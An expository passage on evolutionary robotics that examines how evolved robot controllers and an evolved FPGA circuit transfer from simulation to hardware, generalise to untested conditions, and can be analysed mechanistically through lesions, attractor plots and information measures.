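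The simulator's formula is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't push the body. But a robot goes fastest in this simulator if it raises the returning legs as high as possible and keeps the pushing legs on the ground, and the formula is nearly right for that gait. The simulator is badly wrong only about robots that walk badly, which score poorly anyway. By contrast, the error in Feldt's aircraft simulator gave the worst solutions a perfect score.

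Reliable controllers evolved within about 3,500 generations, and Jakobi reports that they made the real robot walk, turn away from obstacles and back off after a collision. He doesn't say how many trials he ran, so this is weaker evidence than the 260 counted trials with the other two robots. The experiment also didn't test random variation, because Jakobi didn't vary the simulated physics, which was already close enough to reality for robots that walked well.

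### Choosing what matters in advance

All three simulators worked because Jakobi knew which features the controllers should use. For the gantry robot, he knew that brightness separated the shapes from the walls even under the flashing lamps. If sunlight had raised the brightness of some of the black wall to 14, the simulator would not have selected for controllers that could cope with it.

A designer can also leave something useful out of a simulator. Jakobi acknowledged that a minimal simulator stops evolution from exploiting features of the real world that nobody has thought of. This protects against accidental cues such as the bolts on the gantry robot, but it also rules out helpful, reliable ones. Jakobi also noted that, for many robots, it may not be obvious beforehand what successful behaviour will involve.

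Roboticists now often use a broader technique called domain randomisation, which trains a controller across many simulated environments that differ in properties such as lighting, texture, mass and delay. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with some of the field's most impressive results, including drones that race at the level of human champions. Some versions adjust the range of each property automatically, either by widening it as the controller improves or by estimating it from recordings of the real system. But domain randomisation can only vary quantities that the simulator contains.

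### Using a few hardware trials to check the simulator

Jakobi's method doesn't use the real robot until evolution has finished. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe an alternative, the transferability approach, which makes the search take account of where the simulator is unreliable. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run every controller in simulation and record how the robot behaves.
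2. Run one of them on the real robot, and measure how far the real behaviour departs from the simulated behaviour.
3. Use the controllers tried on the robot so far to predict the departure for all the others, on the assumption that controllers which behave alike in simulation will transfer alike.
4. Select controllers for a high simulated score and a small predicted departure, then repeat.

Selecting for two things means keeping every controller that no other controller beats on both. Suppose controller A scores 90 with a predicted departure of 0.8, B scores 70 with 0.1, and C scores 60 with 0.3. A survives because it has the highest score, and B survives because it has the smallest predicted departure. C drops out because B beats it on both. Selecting on the simulated score alone would have favoured A, whose high score might come from an error in the simulator.

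Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the approach on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one. In each case, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues later used a learned model of transfer when optimising the walk of DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot (*Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*).

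The main advantage of this approach over Jakobi's is that nobody needs to know what is wrong with the simulator. Its weak point is the assumption in step 3. The arena controllers C1 and C2 behaved similarly but worked on different principles, so a good hardware result for one might have been weak evidence about the other. Another limitation is that the hardware trials show where the simulator matches one particular laboratory.

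Aljalbout and colleagues describe a simpler check, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which measures how well a simulator's scores predict real ones. The tester scores several controllers in simulation and on the robot, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. A value near 1 suggests that improvements in simulation will carry over to the robot, while a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are little help.

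However, the correlation does not measure how much performance drops between simulation and the robot. If four controllers succeed 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time in simulation but 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% on the robot, the correlation is exactly 1. It may also give no information about a controller unlike those in the sample, which evolution could well produce if the simulator has an error to exploit.

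### A second simulator in place of the robot

In 2020, Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari studied a way to test automatically designed controllers for robot swarms without hardware. The experimenter designs controllers in one simulator, then scores them in a second simulator with different settings, which they call a pseudo-reality. If a controller's performance drops much more than its rivals' performance, it probably fits the original simulator too closely.

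Ligot and Birattari designed robot controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, and reproduced two effects already seen when swarms moved from simulation to physical robots. Scores fell, and the ranking of design methods could reverse, with evolved neural networks first beating controllers built from ready-made modules and then losing to them. Both effects also appeared when the simulators swapped roles. A controller can therefore lose performance simply because its new surroundings are different, even if they are no more complicated.

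Testing a controller in a pseudo-reality, a second simulator that differs from the one used to design it, is inexpensive and can rule out a fragile design before anyone builds or damages a robot. But the test assumes that the two simulators differ in ways that resemble the difference between simulation and reality, so a good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one. For example, if neither simulator models a battery losing voltage, a controller that needs a full battery will pass in both.

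### Rewarding controllers for coping with many settings

Besides transfer to hardware, a robot may face other new conditions, such as a bigger room or a different starting point. The obvious precaution is to score every controller in many settings, but this leaves fewer trials for other parts of the evolutionary process.

Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011), in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, adapted the transferability approach to this problem. They divided the settings into three sets, as is common in machine learning. Every controller ran in a small training set. A few also ran in a larger validation set, and their results helped predict how the others would perform there. The experimenters used the test set only to assess the final controllers.

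If G(cᵢ) is the number of validation settings in which a tested controller cᵢ succeeds, the predicted number for an untested controller c is

Ĝ(c) = Σᵢ G(cᵢ) d(cᵢ, c)⁻² / Σᵢ d(cᵢ, c)⁻²

Here d(cᵢ, c) measures how differently the two controllers behaved in the training trial. It counts the sensor and motor readings that differ, after reducing each reading to 0 or 1. Suppose one tested controller succeeded in 170 settings and another in 20, and the new controller is twice as far from the second as from the first. The first result then counts four times as much as the second, so the predicted number of successes is (4 × 170 + 20)/5 = 140. Selection favours a high prediction as well as a high training score, and the program tests one more controller on the full validation set in each generation.

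One of the two tasks Pinville and colleagues used was a simulated T-maze in which the robot receives two letters in sequence. It has to turn left if the letters are A then X, and right otherwise. The 180 validation settings differed in the size of the maze and the robot's starting position and heading. Pinville and colleagues gave each of five methods a budget of about 3.8 million evaluations and ran each method 20 times.

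| Settings in which each controller ran | Generations within the budget | Runs that produced a controller successful in at least 150 of 180 settings |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19,000 | 0 of 20 |
| All 180 | 110 | 1 of 20 |
| The same 10 throughout | 1,900 | 6 of 20 |
| A new random 10 each generation | 1,900 | 12 of 20 |
| One, plus the prediction | 10,000 | 14 of 20 |

Controllers evolved in a single setting quickly reached perfect training scores, but the best of them typically succeeded in only 3 of the 180 validation settings. Running every controller in all 180 settings was hardly better, because the budget ran out after 110 generations.

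The method with the prediction reached a median of 170 validation settings, compared with 153 for the method with new random sets of ten. Among successful runs, it also needed about a third as many evaluations. The difference between 14 and 12 successful runs could easily be due to chance, so the method's advantage here was mainly speed.

The controllers from this method succeeded in a median of 150 of the 180 test settings, none of which had played a part in evolution. But the test mazes came from the same range of sizes as the validation mazes, and the starting positions came from a narrower range than in validation. The result shows that the controllers could handle new combinations of familiar conditions.

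In the second task, a robot had to carry up to four balls to a basket. The 600 test settings used a slightly larger arena than the 30 validation settings, with more starting positions and headings. Controllers evolved on random selections from the validation settings collected a median of 2.13 balls in those settings but only 0.74 in the test settings. For controllers evolved with the prediction, the median fell much less, from 2.63 to 2.23.

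Pinville and colleagues named the random-selection method after Jakobi, but they took only his idea of changing conditions between evaluations. They drew the conditions repeatedly from a fixed list and did not separate the relevant features from filler, so the method's poor result with the balls isn't strong evidence against minimal simulations. All of these experiments used a simple simulator without friction or slipping, and none of the controllers ran on a real robot.

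### Environments that evolution never sees

A test set is useful only while it has no influence on selection. An experimenter who uses it to choose between methods needs another test set to evaluate the chosen method, just as they need fresh trials to evaluate a winning controller.

In *The Cost of Becoming*, Saad Saoud (2026) kept some environments out of evolution to compare ways of encoding a controller in its genotype. A direct encoding lists the controller's parameters, while a developmental encoding sets the starting state of a process that builds the controller in many small steps, loosely as an embryo grows. One hope is that developmental encodings will produce more robust and adaptable controllers.

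Simulated walking robots evolved in three environments, and Saad Saoud then scored them in others. Each encoding had 30 runs, paired so that they started from the same random genotypes. Each run counted as one observation, however many robots it contained. The fitness function was

F = 1.00D − 0.28E − 0.83I + 0.79R

where D is the distance travelled, E the energy used, I the instability and R the recovery from disturbances. Saad Saoud fixed the weights before the main experiment, which prevented anyone from adjusting them later to favour one encoding.

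The developmental encoding showed no reliable advantage in the unseen environments. The paper doesn't give the scores from those environments, so readers can't tell whether the two encodings did equally well or whether the comparison was too noisy to show a difference. In the training environments, the median difference was 0.231 in favour of direct encoding, with a 95% interval from 0.342 in its favour to 0.176 against it.

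Controllers with a developmental encoding had no clear advantage over those with a direct encoding in new surroundings, but they coped better with internal damage. When Saad Saoud disabled one module of each finished controller, the developmental controllers lost a median of 0.363 fitness points, while the directly encoded ones lost 0.491. A controller may generalise well to one kind of change and badly to another, so a single score for "unseen conditions" depends heavily on which conditions the tester chose.

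### Searching for conditions that cause failure

Testers can also let a program choose the conditions, in a process that resembles evolution with the goal reversed. The controller stays fixed while the program varies numbers that describe the environment and keeps the variants in which the robot does worst.

Suppose four features of a room can each take ten values, which gives 10,000 possible rooms, and the robot fails in only one of them. Three hundred random trials have about a 3% chance of including that room. Now suppose the robot's score falls steadily as the room becomes more like that one. A search that changes one feature by one step at a time, and always moves to the neighbouring room with the lowest score, reaches the failure in at most 36 moves. With up to eight neighbours to try at each move, the search takes no more than 288 trials.

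If the robot does equally well in all the other 9,999 rooms, however, the search has no differences in score to guide it and does no better than chance. Noise in the scores also slows the search, because the program may have to repeat trials to find out in which neighbouring room the robot really does worse.

Some methods search for test conditions during training. Pinville and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Antonio Berlanga and colleagues evolved sets of test conditions alongside robot controllers. The final assessment covered all possible conditions, including any that evolution had already used, and Pinville and colleagues object that this makes it a poor measure of generalisation.

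The 2026 survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes a similar method for reinforcement learning, called adversarial training. A second program learns to destabilise the robot by applying disturbances, while the robot's controller learns to resist them. The designer still has to limit the strength of the disturbances, since a strong enough push will knock over any robot. If the limit is too low, the controller may never train against the forces it will face in use.

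A search that finds a failure proves that the controller can fail and gives the designer a specific case to examine. It doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use, because the program looked for bad conditions instead of sampling conditions as often as they occur in use. For the same reason, a search of 300 trials without a failure doesn't justify the 1% upper bound on the failure rate that 300 random trials would give. The search may be more or less reassuring than random trials, depending on how good it is.

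### Variation that nobody generates

A search can only vary the conditions that its parameters describe. For example, no search over the arena robot's starting position, heading and noise would have revealed that C1 fails when the walls are low. The ranges in Jakobi's simulators, the differences between two simulators and the list of environments in a test set have the same limitation.

Trials on hardware are a partial exception, because a real room varies in ways that nobody planned. For example, daylight upset the Sussex group's gantry controllers, but trials in a laboratory without windows would not have revealed that problem.

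## Can analysing the mechanism predict behaviour that was never tested?

An experimenter who knows how a controller works may be able to predict its behaviour in untested conditions. The Sussex group tried this with C1 and C2, the best controllers from their two highest-scoring arena populations. Their first prediction was wrong about C2, which they discovered only by running it in new arenas. They then analysed C2 in a different way and made much more progress.

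Both controllers evolved in an arena with a radius of 20 units and walls 15 units high. Both came close to the best possible score there, and C1 did slightly better than C2.

### How C1 reaches the centre

Cliff and colleagues started with a diagram of 15 units and a tangle of links. They pruned the idle units, set aside the circuits that dealt only with collisions, and switched off the internal noise. The robot drove almost as well without the noise, and its route to the centre now fell into clear phases:

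1. Near the wall, light reaching the left sensor excites unit 2, which vetoes unit 12. The robot turns tightly until it faces the dark wall.
2. The view darkens and unit 2 goes quiet. Unit 12 comes on for a moment and starts a tight turn the other way.
3. The view brightens again, so unit 2 vetoes unit 12 once more. By now unit 12 has switched on unit 13, which keeps itself on through its own feedback, much like the generator units that Husbands and colleagues studied. The robot drives in a wide curve towards the centre.
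4. At the centre the walls fill more of the view, so it darkens. Unit 2 goes quiet, unit 12 comes on, and the robot spins on the spot.

Unit 2 therefore switches the robot between approaching and spinning. In the first generation, that unit was the input unit for the front right whisker. C1 steers away from walls by sight before the whiskers touch them, so the whisker had become useless and its unit could be used for something else.

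The analysis also explained why the spinning robot drifts a little. Unit 11 cuts out now and then, which shifts the spin sideways. The sensors register the same brightness across a fairly large area around the centre, so a robot that drifts is more likely to pass over the exact centre, where the score is highest. If it drifts out of this area, the view brightens, unit 2 comes back on and the robot approaches again.

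### C2 and its unused eye

C2's light sensors have the same 45-degree field of view as C1's, but they point 60 degrees to either side of the robot's midline instead of 6. C2 drives backwards, and at the centre it makes small circles instead of spinning.

The controller's diagram became easier to read once the group redrew it with connection strengths. Because each unit halves its input, a unit with only one incoming link acts like a link with a strength of 0.5 and twice the usual delay. Two parallel links act like one link with a strength of 2. Evolution had in effect produced links of different strengths, although the experimenters had fixed every link's strength at 1.

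Unit 1 matters most in the redrawn network. When the right light sensor receives enough light, unit 1 vetoes unit 15 and the robot turns tightly. Away from the centre, turning soon darkens the view and ends the veto, so the robot travels in a straight line with short bursts of turning. The view stays bright enough for the turn to continue only near the centre.

The left light sensor seemed to do nothing. Its unit can only send vetoes, and only when its total input exceeds 0.75, which never happened in the recorded runs. The group concluded that C2 used one eye, but specified that the unit was redundant for the behaviour they had recorded. All those runs took place between walls 15 units high. Lower walls would leave more of the white floor and ceiling in view, so the left sensor's unit could well cross its threshold. Inactivity in the recordings therefore justifies deleting a part only for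 the range of conditions they cover.

### Changing the height of the walls

In December 1992 the group believed that both controllers depended on the arena's proportions, because each seemed to recognise the centre by a particular brightness. This was reasonable, since in both networks the amount of light reaching a sensor controls what the robot does at the centre.

Cliff and colleagues (1993) considered a controller that worked in only one shape of arena too specialised, so they evolved eight new populations in which the wall height varied randomly between 5 and 40 units from trial to trial. The best controller from each of the two highest-scoring populations performed about equally well at every height, though slightly worse than C1 and C2 did in their original arena.

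For comparison, the group then ran C1 and C2 over the same range of heights. They had expected C1 to get rapidly worse as the walls dropped below 15, and it did. C2 performed about equally well at all heights, and better than the controllers that had evolved with varied walls.

Wall height may explain why C1 failed. Seen from the centre, a wall 15 units high spans roughly 40 degrees vertically, which nearly fills a light sensor's 45-degree view. A wall 5 units high spans only about 15 degrees, so the view from there is much brighter. Unit 2 then probably stays on, and the robot never settles into its spin.

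Anyone choosing between the controllers by their scores in the original arena would have picked C1, the fragile one. The first analysis would not have helped much, because it predicted that both controllers would fail. A simple behavioural test did tell them apart, but the group ran it only as a check on another experiment.

C1 was fragile in some ways, but it could still approach the centre when the noise inside its units was eight times as strong as during evolution. Someone who had tested it with extra noise might have called it robust, and would still have been surprised by how it behaved with low walls.

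Cliff and colleagues attribute C2's success to strong selection for robustness, because the trials were noisy and only the worst of eight runs counted. That can't be the whole explanation, since C1 evolved under the same selection and did not generalise. With only a few controllers to compare, luck may explain much of C2's success. For the same reason, the fact that C2 outperformed the controllers evolved with varied walls doesn't show that varying the walls was a mistake.

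Several years later, Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, warned about explanations of evolved systems in which a network builds an internal model of what it sees. Such explanations, they wrote, may be "internally consistent, computationally plausible, and entirely wrong". The brightness explanation of C2 didn't involve an internal model, but it was wrong in a similar way. It fitted every run the group had recorded, but all of those runs used the same wall height.

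### Mapping where the robot goes next

To find out why C2 worked, the group stopped following signals through the network one at a time and treated the robot and the arena as a single system. The arena is round and evenly lit, so for a fixed wall height, what a light sensor receives depends only on its distance from the centre, r, and the angle θ between the direction it points and the line from the centre to the sensor. Every situation the robot can be in is therefore a point on a plot of r against θ.

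The analysis went roughly as follows:

1. For a given wall height, calculate the brightness that each light sensor receives at every point on the plot.
2. Lay the plots for the left and right sensors over each other, and divide the result into regions where both readings stay the same. With walls 5 units high there were more than 150 regions.
3. For each region, work out the state in which the network's main feedback loops settle, and what the wheels then do.
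4. Draw an arrow at each point to show how r and θ will most likely change.
5. Follow the arrows to find the attractors, which are the points where nearby paths end up.

A point where r and θ both stop changing does not have to be a robot at rest. This is easiest to see if we treat the robot as a single point and let θ be the angle between its direction of travel and the line from the centre. If it moves at speed v and turns at a rate ω, then

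dr/dt = v cos θ

dθ/dt = ω − (v/r) sin θ

Both rates are zero when θ is a right angle and r equals v divided by the magnitude of ω. The robot then circles the centre at a constant distance, which is smaller when it turns more tightly.

These equations also show why the light sensors are necessary. If v and ω never changed, the robot would drive in a circle wherever it started, and nothing would move that circle towards the centre. C2 has an attractor near the centre because its turning depends on brightness.

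With walls 5 units high, the analysis predicted two attractors, one much stronger than the other. The group plotted the robot's actual paths in the same way, and the paths agreed closely with the arrows. Cliff and colleagues reported that C2 has at least one attractor corresponding to near-optimal behaviour at any wall height, and concluded that it works in circular arenas of any height. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff give the analysis in more detail in *Circle in the round*.

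This claim goes well beyond the tests, which covered wall heights from 5 to 40. It can't hold for every height, because with a wall of height zero the robot would see only white, and no controller could find the centre by sight. The claim must have a lower limit, and the tests show only that this limit is below 5.

The result also depends on several things that the analysis kept fixed:

- The arena is circular, with a radius of 20, and contains nothing but the robot.
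- The walls are evenly black, the floor and ceiling are white, and the lighting is uniform.
- The network settles quickly compared with the robot's movement.
- Noise does not usually push the robot off the most likely path.

A window in the wall would make brightness depend on the robot's compass direction as well as on r and θ, so the plot would no longer cover every situation. The robot was also simulated, so the analysis does not show how a physical copy would behave.

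This case is limited evidence that analysis can predict untested behaviour, because the group already knew that C2 coped with different walls when they did the second analysis. For heights between 5 and 40, the analysis explained a result instead of predicting one. A stronger test would be to analyse a controller, predict something surprising, and only then run the trial.

### Wide diamonds

Randall Beer did this with a simulated agent that moves left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, describes a controller with seven sensory neurons, one for each of seven rays that measure distance, five interneurons and two motor neurons. The interneurons all connect to one another, and each neuron changes gradually according to an equation of the form

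τ ds/dt = −s + Σⱼ wⱼ σ(sⱼ + bⱼ) + I

where s is the neuron's state and I is any input from a ray. Each wⱼ is the strength of a connection from another neuron, bⱼ is a constant that sets how easily that neuron becomes active, and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron responds.

The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It lines up with the falling object, sweeps back and forth beneath it, then either stays or moves away.

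Beer first tested what the agent responded to. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42.4. A corner on either side of the object was enough to make the agent avoid it, while the corner pointing down at the agent made almost no difference. The agent was mainly judging width. It generally caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided wider ones, but it also caught some around 40 units wide. It had not been trained on objects of in-between shapes, so a mistake there was not very surprising, but the cause was unclear.

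Beer plotted the agent's movements together with the output of one interneuron. The paths for objects starting on the left and on the right formed two bundles, which crossed every time the agent swept past the object. For circles, the bundles crossed three times and then merged at the midline instead of crossing a fourth time, and the agent stayed under the object. Each crossing happened earlier for wider objects. At a width of around 40, the bundles merged at the third crossing, which produced the unexpected catches.

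Two crossings remained. Beer predicted that even wider objects would make the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first, so the agent would catch diamonds in two more ranges of width, both beyond any it had encountered during evolution. Tests on diamonds up to 100 units wide confirmed this. Catches increased between widths of about 47.7 and 54.5, fell, and then rose gradually from about 59.

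Beer could also predict roughly where these ranges would begin. For each position of a motionless object, Beer calculated the sideways speed at which the agent would eventually settle. In some positions the agent moves towards the object, in some it moves away, and in a central region it stops. The top of that region is at a height of

y = mw/2

where w is the object's width and m is the slope of one of the rays. Doubling the width doubles the height of the region, so it rises to meet each of the crossings in turn. The agent's neurons respond with a delay, which makes it overshoot the midline on each sweep. It catches an object when a sweep runs out of momentum inside the stopping region.

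A tester who knew nothing about the neurons could have found the same errors by trying wider and wider diamonds. But tests up to 45 units would have given no reason to expect more catches at 50, and the analysis did. The analysis also covers widths that nobody could test one by one. For wide enough objects, the stopping region is so large that every path ends in it, so further increases in width cause no more switches between catching and avoiding.

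### The same task, a different agent

Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, evolved agents for the same task with the same type of network. Every agent evolved for the original task told the objects apart by width, although Beer had originally suggested that agents might tell smooth objects from pointed ones. The agent under study avoided a circle enlarged to the width of a diamond and caught a diamond shrunk to the width of a circle. As with C2, a natural explanation had been wrong, but this time tests of behaviour alone were enough to correct it.

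Fitzpatrick's agent did not make the mistakes that Beer had predicted for wide objects. In tests with objects up to about 60 units wide, it approached those about 20 to 30 units wide and avoided all the others. Beer's agent would have caught some of the objects that Fitzpatrick's agent avoided.

The two agents also differed in when they became committed to a response. Fitzpatrick changed the object's shape partway through its fall and found a limited period during which the change affected the outcome. When Beer did the same with the other agent, it seemed to become committed and uncommitted several times, and the outcome remained uncertain until the agent had almost finished moving. An accurate analysis of one controller can therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both have the same body, task and arrangement of neurons.

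### Removing parts to see what they do

A lesion experiment disables part of a controller and measures what changes. When Beer removed interneuron 10, avoidance of diamonds barely changed, falling from 99.38% to 99.18%. Performance at catching circles fell from 95.08% to 88.77%, because the neuron has a small but important effect at one moment. The neuron had seemed unlikely to matter because it is hard to activate and inhibits itself, and an analyst who kept only the most active neurons would have missed its effect.

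Lesions can also test an explanation. Interneuron 9 drives the agent's sweeps in one direction. Beer's analysis suggested that, on the last sweep before a catch, interneuron 12 cuts interneuron 9 off early, and that this stops the agent under a circle. If so, cutting the connection from 12 to 9 at just that moment should make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle. When Beer cut it, the agent did overshoot and avoid the circle. This prediction is much more specific than predicting that damage will make performance worse, which would be true of many connections.

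However, the effect of removing a whole part can be hard to interpret. Fitzpatrick points out that blinding one of the agent's sensors affects its ability to find and follow the object as well as to judge its width. Fitzpatrick instead left every sensor working but fed one of them the readings for the opposite shape. Only two of the seven sensors mattered much for telling the shapes apart.

Another difficulty is that parts can back each other up. Suppose either of two units can steer the robot on its own. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both stops the robot. Alon Keinan and colleagues addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly between players. A unit's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance when it is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching on the controller's units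 one by one. If the working robot scores 100, each of the two backup units adds 100 when it comes on first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 50.

These values describe the conditions in which the experimenter ran the robot. If C2's left light sensor was idle in the original arena, its value there would be zero, but we could not infer from it what the sensor does when the walls are lower. To predict behaviour in a new arena, the experimenter still needs to explain why the part matters, as Beer did for the connection between interneurons 12 and 9.

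### Following the information

Some researchers measure what a part's activity reveals about the world instead of removing it. For two signals X and Y, the mutual information in bits is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x, y) is how often the two values occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs at all. If circles and diamonds are equally common, and a neuron is always on for diamonds and off for circles, the neuron's activity carries one bit about the shape.

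This method showed that some evolved agents, when comparing the sizes of two objects, used their own position to remember the size of the first. This suggests that an agent pushed sideways before the second object fell should misjudge which object was larger.

A part can carry information that the controller never uses. In Fitzpatrick's agent, the activity of all five interneurons was related to the object's width, as expected when every sensor feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. An information measure would presumably have picked out all five. To find out which mattered, Fitzpatrick briefly disturbed each neuron at different times as the object fell. Disturbing three of them had little effect at any time, but disturbing either of the other two during a limited period could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. When the object started on the other side,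 the matching pair on the opposite side of the network mattered instead.

More elaborate measures try to track information as it moves from one part to another. Transfer entropy, for example, measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. Candadai cites a test of this method by Ito and colleagues on a simulated network whose connections they knew. A version that considered delays of only one time step found 36% of the true connections, and one that allowed for different delays found up to 73%. Missed connections matter less for an evolved controller, because we can read its connections from the genotype, but the result shows that such a measure can give an incomplete map.

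### Larger controllers

All of these successes involve tiny networks, and even those took a great deal of work. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark praised Beer's paper as a "tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling", which also suggests how much effort an agent with 14 neurons can require. Fitzpatrick considered networks of this kind hard to analyse once they have more than two neurons, and had great difficulty tracing the cause of a slight difference in a single one.

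The plots that worked well for C2 depend on having very few variables. If we divide each variable into 100 steps, a plot of r against θ has 10,000 points to calculate. A fixed obstacle in the arena would break the symmetry, so the plot would need the robot's position in two directions and its heading, which makes a million points. If the obstacle could also move, there would be five variables and ten billion points. These counts leave out the network's own state, which the analysis of C2 could ignore by assuming that the feedback loops settled quickly.

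Beer couldn't assume that the agent's neurons settled before the scene in front of it changed, because both changed at about the same rate. The agent's speeds with settled neurons explained most of its behaviour, but not why some paths stopped in the central region while others passed through, so Beer also had to study how the neurons moved towards their settled states. The complete system had 16 variables, far too many to plot. Beer argued that an agent's normal behaviour visits only a tiny part of the possible states, and that a few well-chosen variables can be enough to describe that part. Beer found a useful set of three by trying different combinations.

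This makes larger systems more manageable, but it brings back the problem with C2's left light sensor. Variables that describe normal behaviour well may be the wrong ones for the unfamiliar situations we want to predict.

Lesion methods scale differently, because the experimenter only has to run the controller and does not need its equations. Removing one unit at a time takes as many experiments as there are units, but testing every combination takes 16,384 experiments for 14 units and more than 10³⁰ for 100 units. An experimenter can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings of the units, though this is less precise.

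Information measures are limited by data in a similar way. If we sort each neuron's activity into ten levels, five neurons have 100,000 possible joint states, and ten neurons have ten billion. Most of these states would never appear in a recording of realistic length, so the experimenter has to look at a few neurons at a time or assume something about how their activity combines.

Many robot policies now have millions of connections and take whole camera images as input, whereas C2 took only two brightness values. Experimenters can still disable or disturb parts of such a policy, but usually only in large groups. Disturbing each of Fitzpatrick's five interneurons at 30 different moments would take 150 runs. Doing the same to each of a million units would take 30 million runs, and each run would cover only the situation in which the experimenter had placed the robot.

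## What can analysis establish when the mechanism stays partly unexplained?

C2 and Beer's agent existed only in simulation, so the people analysing them could record every unit and knew every rule the units followed. With a physical circuit, an analyst can take fewer measurements and may not know which physical effects matter. Adrian Thompson, a colleague of the Sussex group, had already evolved robot controllers in hardware. He ran into this problem with a small circuit that tells two musical tones apart almost perfectly. After months of analysis, part of its mechanism was still unexplained.

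### Telling two tones apart without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose memory sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from. Rewriting the memory changes the circuit without changing the silicon. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip with 64 × 64 cells. Each cell needed 18 bits, so the genotype was 1,800 bits long.

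The circuit received a square wave, which switches between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. With a clock, the circuit could easily tell the tones apart by counting ticks between switches, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

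A population of 50 genotypes evolved for 5,000 generations, with an average of 2.7 mutations per genotype. Every candidate ran on the real chip, which received ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each tone, and the fitness was

F = (1/10) |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₁₀ Σ i(10 kHz)|

where each i is the integrator's reading for one tone, and k₁ and k₁₀ are constants. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. With equal constants, slight errors in the integrator gave such circuits a small score, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson solved this by making the constants differ by less than 1%.

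The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 1,100 the output was almost perfectly steady for the lower tone, but a solution with very odd waveforms then replaced this partial one. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, though occasional spikes remained until about generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Engineers treat the cells of such a chip as logic gates, which output 0 or 1. Physically they are amplifiers, and they behave like logic gates only if their outputs have time to settle before their inputs change. Designers follow rules that guarantee this, especially for feedback loops. Thompson imposed no such rules, so evolution could use any physical behaviour of the transistors.

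### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson first traced every path to the output and removed the cells that weren't on one, which left about half. The Sussex group had pruned C1 and C2 in the same way. This is safe in a simulation, where units can affect one another only through programmed links, but not in silicon, where cells can also interact in other ways.

In a second method, a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and ran the fitness test for longer than it had run during evolution. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise, it left the output fixed. At the end, only 32 cells still affected the score. Some of them had no path to the output, so the first method had wrongly removed them.

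Even the longer tests missed some effects. Fixing any one of several cells in the top left corner lowered the score too little to notice, but fixing all of them visibly worsened performance. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the occasional spikes.

In Thompson's account, the effect of fixing an unconnected cell depended on which cell it was. Fixing one in the top left corner only added stray pulses or delayed the output slightly. Fixing one at the bottom right severely impaired the chip's performance, even though the output of that cell's function wasn't connected to anything. Two working connections passed through the cell, but they remained in place during the test. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Damn Interesting's popular retelling, *On the Origin of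 Circuits*, puts the number of working cells at 37 and describes a more uniform effect, in which disabling any one of the unconnected cells stopped the chip from telling the tones apart.

### Other temperatures and other silicon

During evolution the chip was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. It also tolerated some variation in the frequency of the input tones. At 31.2°C the output was steadily high for tones above about 4.5 kHz and steadily low for tones below about 1.6 kHz, but it flickered between those frequencies.

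Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. Heating moved the flickering range to higher frequencies, so the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. Cooling moved the range to lower frequencies and disturbed the output for the 1 kHz tone. The circuit has no time reference except the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature.

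Performance also fell when Thompson loaded the circuit onto another, nominally identical chip. The 1996 paper gives a figure only for a move to a different 10 × 10 region of the original chip, where the fittest circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Those generations would have taken about seven hours at five seconds per test.

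Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that Layzell, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, later found that when a fault disabled the best circuit in an evolved population, another member sometimes still worked because it carried remnants of an older and quite different design. A population can therefore be more robust than its best member, but this helps only someone who has kept the population and can retest it in the new conditions.

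Other evolved circuits shared the sensitivity of Thompson's. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on FPGAs changed with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another.

### A circuit that is still while the pulse lasts

Thompson and Layzell published a detailed analysis of the tone circuit in 1999. The circuit was difficult to probe because test equipment can reach only a small part of an FPGA, as Layzell (1998) pointed out in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. Routing an internal signal to an outside pin also changed the circuit and sometimes stopped it from working.

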